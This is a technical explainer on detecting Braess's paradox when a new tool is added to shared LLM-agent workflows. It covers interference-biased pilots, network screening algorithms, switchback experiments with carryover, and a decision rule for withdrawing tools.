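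Response times from model endpoints also vary. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that they fluctuated on each of five days, in a different pattern each day. Larger models were sometimes faster than smaller ones. A developer who added a tool on Tuesday and compared response times with Monday's could mistake an ordinary change at the provider for the tool's effect.

The paradox is also hard to notice because of how it develops. During the switch, a dashboard would show that agents with the converter are faster than those without it. Once everyone has switched, there is no slower group left for comparison. If demand has grown in the meantime, people may easily mistake that growth for the cause of the longer waits. The loss can also come and go during the day as demand moves in and out of the harmful range.

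Perhaps no one has all the information needed to recognise the problem. A tool provider can see the load on its own servers but usually not the other tools in an agent's route, and the agent's owner knows how long its tasks take but not how many other agents have started using the same option. Even for someone who knows the whole network and every delay function, finding which links to remove can be computationally very hard.

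## How deployers can test an added tool or endpoint

A developer would normally give the converter to a few agents first and compare them with the rest. In the eighteen-agent workflow, agents with the converter finish faster than those without it at every stage of the rollout, even though every agent ends up a minute slower than before the rollout.

### Why a pilot misleads

Suppose that k of the eighteen agents have the converter and the others split evenly between the two old routes. Each shared tool then has about 9 + k/2 users and takes 90 + 5k seconds. An agent with the converter waits at both shared tools. An agent without it waits at one and spends 210 seconds on a private step. Their times are therefore

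with the converter: 2 × (90 + 5k) = 180 + 10k seconds,

without it: (90 + 5k) + 210 = 300 + 5k seconds.

The table gives the averages for whole numbers of agents. When the agents without the converter cannot split evenly, their average is higher than the formula gives, by 5 seconds when there is only one such agent and by less than a second in the other rows.

| Agents with the converter | Seconds with it | Seconds without it | Apparent saving | Average of all eighteen |
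|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | – | 300 |
| 1 | 190 | 305 | 115 | 299 |
| 9 | 270 | 346 | 76 | 308 |
| 17 | 350 | 390 | 40 | 352 |
| 18 | 360 | – | – | 360 |

The apparent saving shrinks but never disappears. A developer who gave the converter to seventeen agents and withheld it from one other for comparison would still find the converter 40 seconds faster.

The cause is *interference*: one agent's result depends on which other agents have the new tool. The agents without the converter should show how agents perform when it doesn't exist, but they queue behind agents that use it. When nine agents use the converter, the other nine are 46 seconds slower, and in the comparison this slowdown looks like a benefit of the converter. The developer needs to know the *full-rollout effect*, the difference between all agents having the tool and none having it, which here is 360 − 300 = 60 seconds.

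Comparing times during the pilot with times before it helps only a little, because with up to five agents in the pilot, both their own average time and the average for all eighteen agents are lower than before.

A larger pilot can also show no difference between the groups. In the earlier example with two queues, 16 requests arrive every second, and opening the new link to all of them raises each request's time from 2.5 seconds to 3. If only 5% of requests may use the link, those requests take 2.25 seconds and the rest take about 2.63. Once the share reaches 12.5%, the link carries as much traffic as it ever will, and both groups take 3 seconds. A trial that splits requests evenly between the groups would therefore show no difference, even though the link has slowed both by 20%.

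### Evidence from shared networks

Internet engineers have measured the same kind of error. In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) had ten applications share one link in a laboratory and varied how many used two connections instead of one. In every mixture, the applications with two connections received twice as much data per second as those with one. When all ten used two, none received more than when all used one, and the share of data they had to resend tripled.

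A pilot can lead a developer to reject a good change as well as accept a bad one. Another test involved pacing, which spaces out the packets a computer sends. Pacing appeared to halve an application's speed, no matter how many other applications used it. But when every application paced its traffic, speeds were the same as when none did, and far less data had to be resent.

Spang and colleagues then ran an experiment with Netflix to test whether limiting the data rate of its videos reduced congestion. Netflix had two similar links to the same internet provider, both congested at peak hours. For five days it limited 95% of the traffic on one link and 5% on the other, covering about 14 million viewing sessions. On each link, sessions with the limit had about 5% lower throughput than those without it. But sessions with the limit on the first link had 12% higher throughput than sessions without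 it on the second link. The limit had relieved congestion for everyone on the first link, including the few sessions it did not apply to, so a comparison within that link could not detect the gain.

A developer with two separate copies of its tools could use the same design, giving the new option to nearly all agents on one copy and almost none on the other. Netflix had thousands of links, but only these two were suitable, and their rates of stalled playback already differed by 20% before the experiment. Copying a software tool is easier than finding a matching link, but the copies must not share processors or a rate limit.

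A staged rollout can reveal interference without a second copy. When LinkedIn released one change to a growing share of participants in a marketplace, the change's measured benefit fell at each stage. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned this pattern into formal tests, which LinkedIn uses to screen its marketplace experiments. One test checks whether participants whose own treatment stays the same between two stages see a larger change in results if more of their competitors received the new feature. This test has little power if all agents share the same tools equally, because they are then equally exposed. A simpler test compares the measured benefit at each stage, assuming that time affects all participants alike.

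A shrinking benefit is evidence of interference, but not of harm. With ten agents in the converter workflow, the apparent saving falls by about 5 seconds for each new user, the same rate as in the harmful case, yet full rollout saves every agent 60 seconds.

Extending the trend to full rollout works better, but only in simple cases. Agents with the converter take 190 seconds when one agent has it, 210 when three do and 240 when six do. These times fall on a straight line, which correctly predicts 360 seconds at eighteen. In the two-queue example, a line through the results at 2.5% and 5% predicts about 7.5 seconds at full rollout instead of 3, because agents stop taking the link once it is no faster.

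An ordinary test can still lead to the right decision despite interference. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies platforms where customers book from a limited stock, such as rooms or drivers. If a change moves the chance of a booking in the same direction however much stock remains, an ordinary test keeps false positives at or below the intended rate and detects real effects better than a test that corrects for interference. If the direction depends on the remaining stock, the ordinary test can be arbitrarily worse.

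That reassurance does not apply to the converter. The converter helps the agent that uses it at every load up to eighteen agents, so its effect looks consistent, but the total effect has the opposite sign. Johari and colleagues' result concerns bookings, and a booking is no less successful when other customers have to wait.

### A test in eight steps

A fuller test has the following steps. A developer can complete the first five before any live agent receives the tool.

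1. Map the routes and the resources they share.
2. Check whether the option set permits the paradox.
3. Measure how the delay at each shared resource rises with load.
4. Compute or simulate the equilibrium with and without the tool.
5. Repeat the calculation over the expected range of demand.
6. Switch the tool on and off for all agents at once.
7. Compare task times for each class of agents.
8. Withdraw the tool after rollout and see whether the effect reverses.

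It is worth first running one agent on an idle system, as described earlier, to catch harms that do not depend on congestion.

### Mapping the routes

For each kind of task, the map should list which tools an agent can use, in what order, and which outputs each tool accepts. Logs are a poor source for the map because they record only the routes agents have taken, while the paradox comes from routes that the new tool opens. It should also list each tool's capacity, including rate limits and processors that several endpoints share.

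If the provider does not publish this information, a developer can load one endpoint heavily and see whether another slows down. The developer also needs a threshold for how much delay matters. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran a similar check on Qwen3-8B, a small model served from one processor. They sent 56 requests at once, made up of 50 background requests and 6 short requests that they monitored. When they switched 42 of the background requests from short answers to long reasoning, the monitored requests slowed down by 0.15 seconds on average. The effect was statistically clear but far below the 5-second threshold they had chosen in advance.

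The number of requests made a much larger difference. Short answers took 2.6 seconds on average when 8 requests arrived together and 14.2 seconds when 56 did. So an endpoint can barely affect another on the same server in one test, yet slow it down badly in a test that adds requests. The check should imitate the change the developer expects, which for a bridge option is usually more requests.

### Screening the option set

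The deployer then compares the map with the immune option sets described earlier, such as a list of endpoints or any matroid. If all agents have the same options, a workflow with a fixed order of steps is immune if its network is series-parallel. Most single workflows are small enough to check by hand, but a registry may contain thousands of tools and change every day.

Checking a network with m links from scratch takes up to about m² steps. Fiorenza and Gorla (2026), in *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox*, reduce the work by keeping the result of the previous check. Starting from a safe network, their method examines only the new link and any previously useless links connected to it. There are three possible outcomes:

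- No route can use the new link without visiting some point twice. A tool that turns search results back into a search query is an example. The network stays safe.
- The link fits the series-parallel structure, as a second search tool beside the first would. The method then checks only the links that have just become useful.
- The link breaks the structure, as the converter does by joining points on two separate routes. The network now permits the paradox.

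Building a network of m links this way takes about m steps per added link on average. With 1,000 links, that is roughly a thousand steps per added link instead of up to a million, ignoring constant factors.

The decremental algorithm that Fiorenza and colleagues published the same year handles removals with a similar average amount of computation. It records the links it finds useless and skips them in later checks. A developer could use it to check whether retiring a tool has made the network safe. Neither algorithm can handle a mix of additions and removals in arbitrary order, which Fiorenza and Gorla describe as a harder problem.

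Both algorithms check only the network's shape. A failed check means that some set of delays would produce the paradox, but the tools' actual delays often won't. A pass is reliable only if the map is complete and delays never fall as load rises. Giving some agents access to an existing tool needs a separate check, because the informational paradox can occur on more networks.

### Why finding the paradox can be hard

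Taking actual delays and traffic into account makes the general problem much harder. Roughgarden proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether removing some set of links from a network would make everyone faster, given its delays and traffic. This means that no known method answers the question quickly for every large network. With 30 optional tools, there are more than a billion sets to consider, and each additional tool doubles the number.

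The problem remains NP-hard with linear delays, even when the loss is as large as linear delays allow, according to the lecture slides *Improving Selfish Routing* (National Technical University of Athens, 2020). In that case, no fast method can guarantee a better network than keeping every link, unless all NP-hard problems turn out to have fast solutions.

Recognising the paradox remains hard when only the slowest link on a route counts, as it might for an agent that makes several calls at once. Fotakis, Kaporis and Lianeas (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Network Design for Bottleneck Routing Games* that the problem is NP-hard in such systems, even with linear delays. The paradox again does not occur in series-parallel networks.

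These results matter most to an operator who inherits a slow system with many tools and wants to know which to remove. A developer about to add one tool has an easier problem, because they only need to compare the equilibrium with the tool to the equilibrium without it. Even if this comparison shows that the new tool is harmless, there could still be a paradox among the older tools.

### Measuring delay against load

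To compute those equilibria, a developer needs to know each shared resource's delay at several loads, including loads higher than today's, because a bridge option can double the number of agents using a tool.

Bench tests can overestimate how much load a server can handle. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes a classification service whose model servers began returning errors at about two-thirds of the per-processor request rate measured in profiling. With a redesigned request dispatcher, the service handled the same traffic on 39 processors instead of 68. A server's capacity depends on how requests reach it, so tests should use the same dispatcher as the live system.

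An error of this size can change the conclusion about whether a new tool helps. Suppose profiling gives 10 seconds per agent for the shared tools in the converter workflow, but they have only two-thirds of the measured capacity and really take 15. The developer would expect the converter to slow agents down only when there are more than 14. In fact, it would slow them down with just ten, from 285 seconds each to 300.

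Measuring only the time to first token can also hide most of a slowdown. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, long reasoning answers took 48 seconds longer on average, and only about 8 of those seconds came before the first token. The server's total output tripled over the same range, but the share of reasoning answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A developer should therefore measure the time of a whole task and, if the tasks have a deadline, count late or failed ones separately.

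False alarms at this step often come from overload, where delay depends on how long the test has been running, or from changes at the provider. Repeating each load at different times of day, in random order, helps separate these effects from a real rise in delay with load.

### Computing the two equilibria

A simple simulation can find an equilibrium from the map and the delay curves. Agents take turns, and each moves to the route that would be quickest given the others' current routes. The simulation stops when no agent can gain by moving.

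This always ends in a congestion game, because every move lowers the same quantity. Goodyear and colleagues note that the eighteen-agent game is a *potential game*, which means that one number, the potential, changes by exactly as much as the moving agent's own time. For a congestion game, the potential is the sum over all resources of

c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r),

where c_r(n) is the delay at resource r with n users and n_r is its current number of users. If an agent leaves one resource and joins another, the sum loses the delay the agent had and gains the delay it now has. Since there are only finitely many ways to assign agents to routes, the potential cannot keep falling forever.

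The converter workflow shows why this process can make everyone slower. With nine agents on each old route, the potential is 2 × 450 for the shared tools plus 18 × 210 for the private steps, or 4,680. The first agent to use the converter cuts its time from 300 seconds to 190, and the potential falls by the same 110. When all eighteen use it, the potential is 2 × 1,710 = 3,420. The agents' total time rises from 5,400 to 6,480 seconds over the same moves, which is possible because each move must lower the potential but not the total time.

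The agents in the simulation have to move one at a time. If they all react to the same delays at once, they may swing between routes forever, as some groups of language-model agents do. If a cache makes an endpoint faster under load, there may be several equilibria, so the simulation should be run from several starting splits.

This kind of simulation predicts what agents do if they always find the fastest route. Real agents may not, so a developer can also run them in a copy of the workflow with simulated delays. The copy must use the same prompts and record of past delays as the real workflow, because these determined whether the paradox appeared in Goodyear and colleagues' experiment.

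### Sweeping demand

The developer should then repeat the calculation at several levels of demand, from the quietest hour to the highest expected peak, with some allowance for growth. In the converter workflow, the harmful range runs from 14 to 42 agents, so a test at only one level could easily miss it.

Varying the measured delays is also sensible. If harm appears only when the shared tools have a third less capacity than measured, the developer may still want a live test, given the errors found in production. If harm appears only at a level of demand the system never reaches, it is a false alarm for now, and the developer can record that level and test again if demand reaches it.

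The sweep also shows when to run the live test. A full-day average can hide the paradox if the tool helps at night and does harm in the afternoon.

### Switching the tool on and off for everyone

A *switchback* experiment alternates, in random order, between periods when the whole system has the tool and periods when it doesn't. Because almost all agents are in the same condition at any moment, agents with the tool no longer slow down a comparison group running at the same time.

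Spang and colleagues used their data from the paired links to see what a switchback would have found. Alternating whole days gave results close to the direct comparison between links, with a wider margin of error. A single change from off to on between Thursday and Friday gave biased results for throughput and two other measures, because people watch more or different video at weekends.

The main difficulty is *carryover*, where one period affects the next. Agents may take hours to discover a new tool, so the converter workflow looks better in the first hours than it does later. Suppose that each hour, half of the agents not yet using the converter switch to it, and that times return to 300 seconds whenever the developer removes it. The table shows the increase in average time that the developer would measure.

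| Length of each "on" period | Data used | Measured increase in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | All | less than 1 |
| 4 hours | All | 25 |
| 8 hours | All | 41 |
| 8 hours | Last four hours | 57 |

The true increase is 60 seconds. With one-hour periods, the early gains almost cancel the later losses, so the converter appears to have no effect.

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analysed how much it helps to discard data after each switch, assuming that the effect of past conditions fades at a steady rate, as in this example. If the developer keeps all the data, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long. Discarding the data from a suitable period after each switch reduces this to a little more than four times as long.

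A developer can choose that period by watching how many agents use the tool after each switch and discarding the data collected before the number settles. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a more formal approach that uses a series of switchbacks to find out how long the carryover lasts. Neither method helps if the effects do not fade. For example, an agent may remember for weeks that the converter was fast, and a development team may rewrite its workflow to depend on the converter.

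Longer periods also mean fewer periods to compare. An eight-hour period may contain thousands of tasks, but they all share the same conditions, so Spang and colleagues treat each period as a single observation. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) says that the power of its tests depends on the number of independent assignments, not only on the amount of data. With three periods on and three off, there are 20 possible orders, so even if the three periods with the tool are the three slowest, this would happen by chance one time in 20. With four of each, the equivalent result would happen by chance one time in 70.

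Detecting a small effect takes many more periods. Suppose that average task times vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 seconds for reasons unrelated to the tool. A few days would be enough to detect the converter's 60-second effect. But a developer would need about 28 days with the tool and 28 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-second increase, which is 5% of the original time.

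Deployers can speed this up by testing on several separate systems. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes designs that switch many units on balanced schedules, so that some have the treatment while others do not. A company with four regions could use each region as a unit if agents in one region never use tools in another.

Knowing how the queue works can also make estimates more precise. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, modelled a server whose customers see a price and a queue before deciding whether to join. The usual analysis of a switchback compares how many customers the server handled under two prices. Li and colleagues used the structure of the queue to derive other estimates, including one that uses only the server's idle time, and proved that one of these estimates is never less accurate than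 the usual one. Their method measures the effect of a small price change, so it does not directly apply to adding or removing a tool, but it might help an operator adjust a congestion price.

Before the real experiment, the developer should run an A/A test, which labels periods as on and off without changing anything. If the results seem to differ between on and off periods, ordinary variation is producing false alarms. Spang and colleagues found no false alarms with any switchback schedule they tried, but they found them for most measures when they used a single switch date.

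*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against switchbacks when carryover is strong, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly. An agent platform may change too rapidly if its provider replaces the model every few weeks.

### Comparing classes of agents

A single group can raise or lower the average across all agents, so the developer should compare times separately for each class of agents with the same task and the same options. Sorting agents by whether they used the new tool would repeat the pilot's error, because the agents that use it can be faster than the others even when everyone is slower than before the tool was added.

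Deployers may also need separate results for two classes that have identical tools but whose routers learn at different rates. In simulations by Michailidis and colleagues, the faster learners had shorter journeys.

Checking more classes raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tool has no effect and the developer checks ten independent classes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change. A developer testing for the strict form of the paradox is less exposed to this problem, because that form requires every class to be slower. When testing for the other forms, the developer should choose the most important classes beforehand or require stronger evidence for each class.

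The developer should also count completed tasks. If a new tool lets agents finish difficult tasks that they used to abandon early, the average time per task may rise even though the service has improved. If users submit fewer tasks when the service is slow, the remaining tasks may finish faster than they would have at the original demand.

### Withdrawing the tool

After full rollout, the developer can remove the tool for all agents until they settle on other routes. If the tool caused the slowdown, task times should return to about their level before the rollout, after allowing for changes in demand. If they stay high, growing demand or a change at the provider is a more likely cause.

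A deployer who removed the tool from only one agent would draw the wrong conclusion. In the converter workflow, that agent's time would rise from 360 seconds to 390, so the converter would seem worth keeping. The deployer would see that the converter slows the agents down only by removing it from a larger group. If k agents give up the converter while the others keep it, those k agents each need about 390 − 5k seconds, which is less than 360 only when k is greater than six.

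Performance can improve after a tool is withdrawn even if the tool was not causing harm. Users may postpone tasks while the tool is missing, just as drivers may stay at home when a road closes. Some tasks may also fail quickly without the tool, which lowers both the load and the average time. Deployers can avoid the effect of postponed tasks by replaying the same set of tasks with and without the tool, and they can detect quick failures by counting failed tasks.

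### A decision rule

Before the live test, the developer should choose the smallest slowdown that would matter, for example 5% of the task time. The developer can then use the results to make the following decisions, which apply only to the levels of demand tested.

| Result | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A lone agent is faster with the tool, every class is slower when all agents have it, and times recover on withdrawal | Braess's paradox | Remove the tool, limit its use, charge a congestion price or add capacity at the shared tools |
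| Some classes are slower and others faster | The tool shifts delay between groups | Weigh the gains against the losses, or restrict access |
| A lone agent is also slower | Interference between tools, or the cost of calling one | Change the tool list or descriptions, then test again |
| Every class is slower, but times do not recover on withdrawal | Growth in demand, a change at the provider or lasting carryover | Keep the decision open and repeat the test |
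| The margin of error rules out a slowdown large enough to matter | No important harm at this demand | Keep the tool, and test again if demand moves into a range where the simulation predicts harm |
| The margin of error includes both no effect and an important slowdown | Too few periods | Extend the test |

The first row also requires a map with a bridge or another option set that permits the paradox. If the option set is immune, the more likely cause of the same measurements is a gap in the map, such as hidden shared capacity, or an endpoint that gets faster under load.

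A developer can skip the live test and release a new tool gradually if the map is reliable and the option set is immune, or if the simulation finds no harm at any plausible demand. During the release, the developer should track the average time across all agents, including those without the tool, and pause if it rises above its earlier level. In the converter workflow, this rule would stop the rollout soon after the sixth agent, when the average passes 300 seconds, while a comparison between agents with and without the tool would never stop it.

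### When other companies share the endpoint

The switchback assumes one developer controls nearly all the agents. At a public model endpoint or search service, a developer may control only a small part of the traffic. Spang and colleagues point out that an experimenter in this position can measure only the effect of changing their own traffic.

Suppose a company owns three of the eighteen agents in the converter workflow, and other companies own the remaining fifteen. The table gives the average time of the three agents in each situation.

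| | Other companies lack the converter | Other companies have it |
|---|---|---|
| The company lacks it | 300 | 377 |
| The company has it | 210 | 360 |

A perfect switchback would show that the converter saves the company 90 seconds if the others lack it and 17 if they have it. Both results are correct, but neither shows that everyone's time rises from 300 seconds to 360 when all of them adopt it. To measure that effect, someone would have to switch the tool on and off for all eighteen agents.

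A larger company is more likely to notice the problem. By the same calculation, a company with more than six of the agents would find the converter harmful if the others already used it. If the others had not yet adopted it, the company would need more than twelve to find harm.

When the company removes the converter from its own agents during the test, the shared tools become faster, and other companies' agents may use the freed capacity. The company can't hold their load constant, and it usually can't see how much it has delayed them.

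The company can run a controlled test by renting private capacity, but the result applies only to its own agents on that capacity. It can also simulate every customer adopting the tool, though it would have to guess the number of customers, their routes and their delays. The endpoint's provider knows the total load and could switch an option it controls on and off for all customers. It would still need the customers' records to find out whether whole tasks became slower, because most tasks also use other providers' tools.
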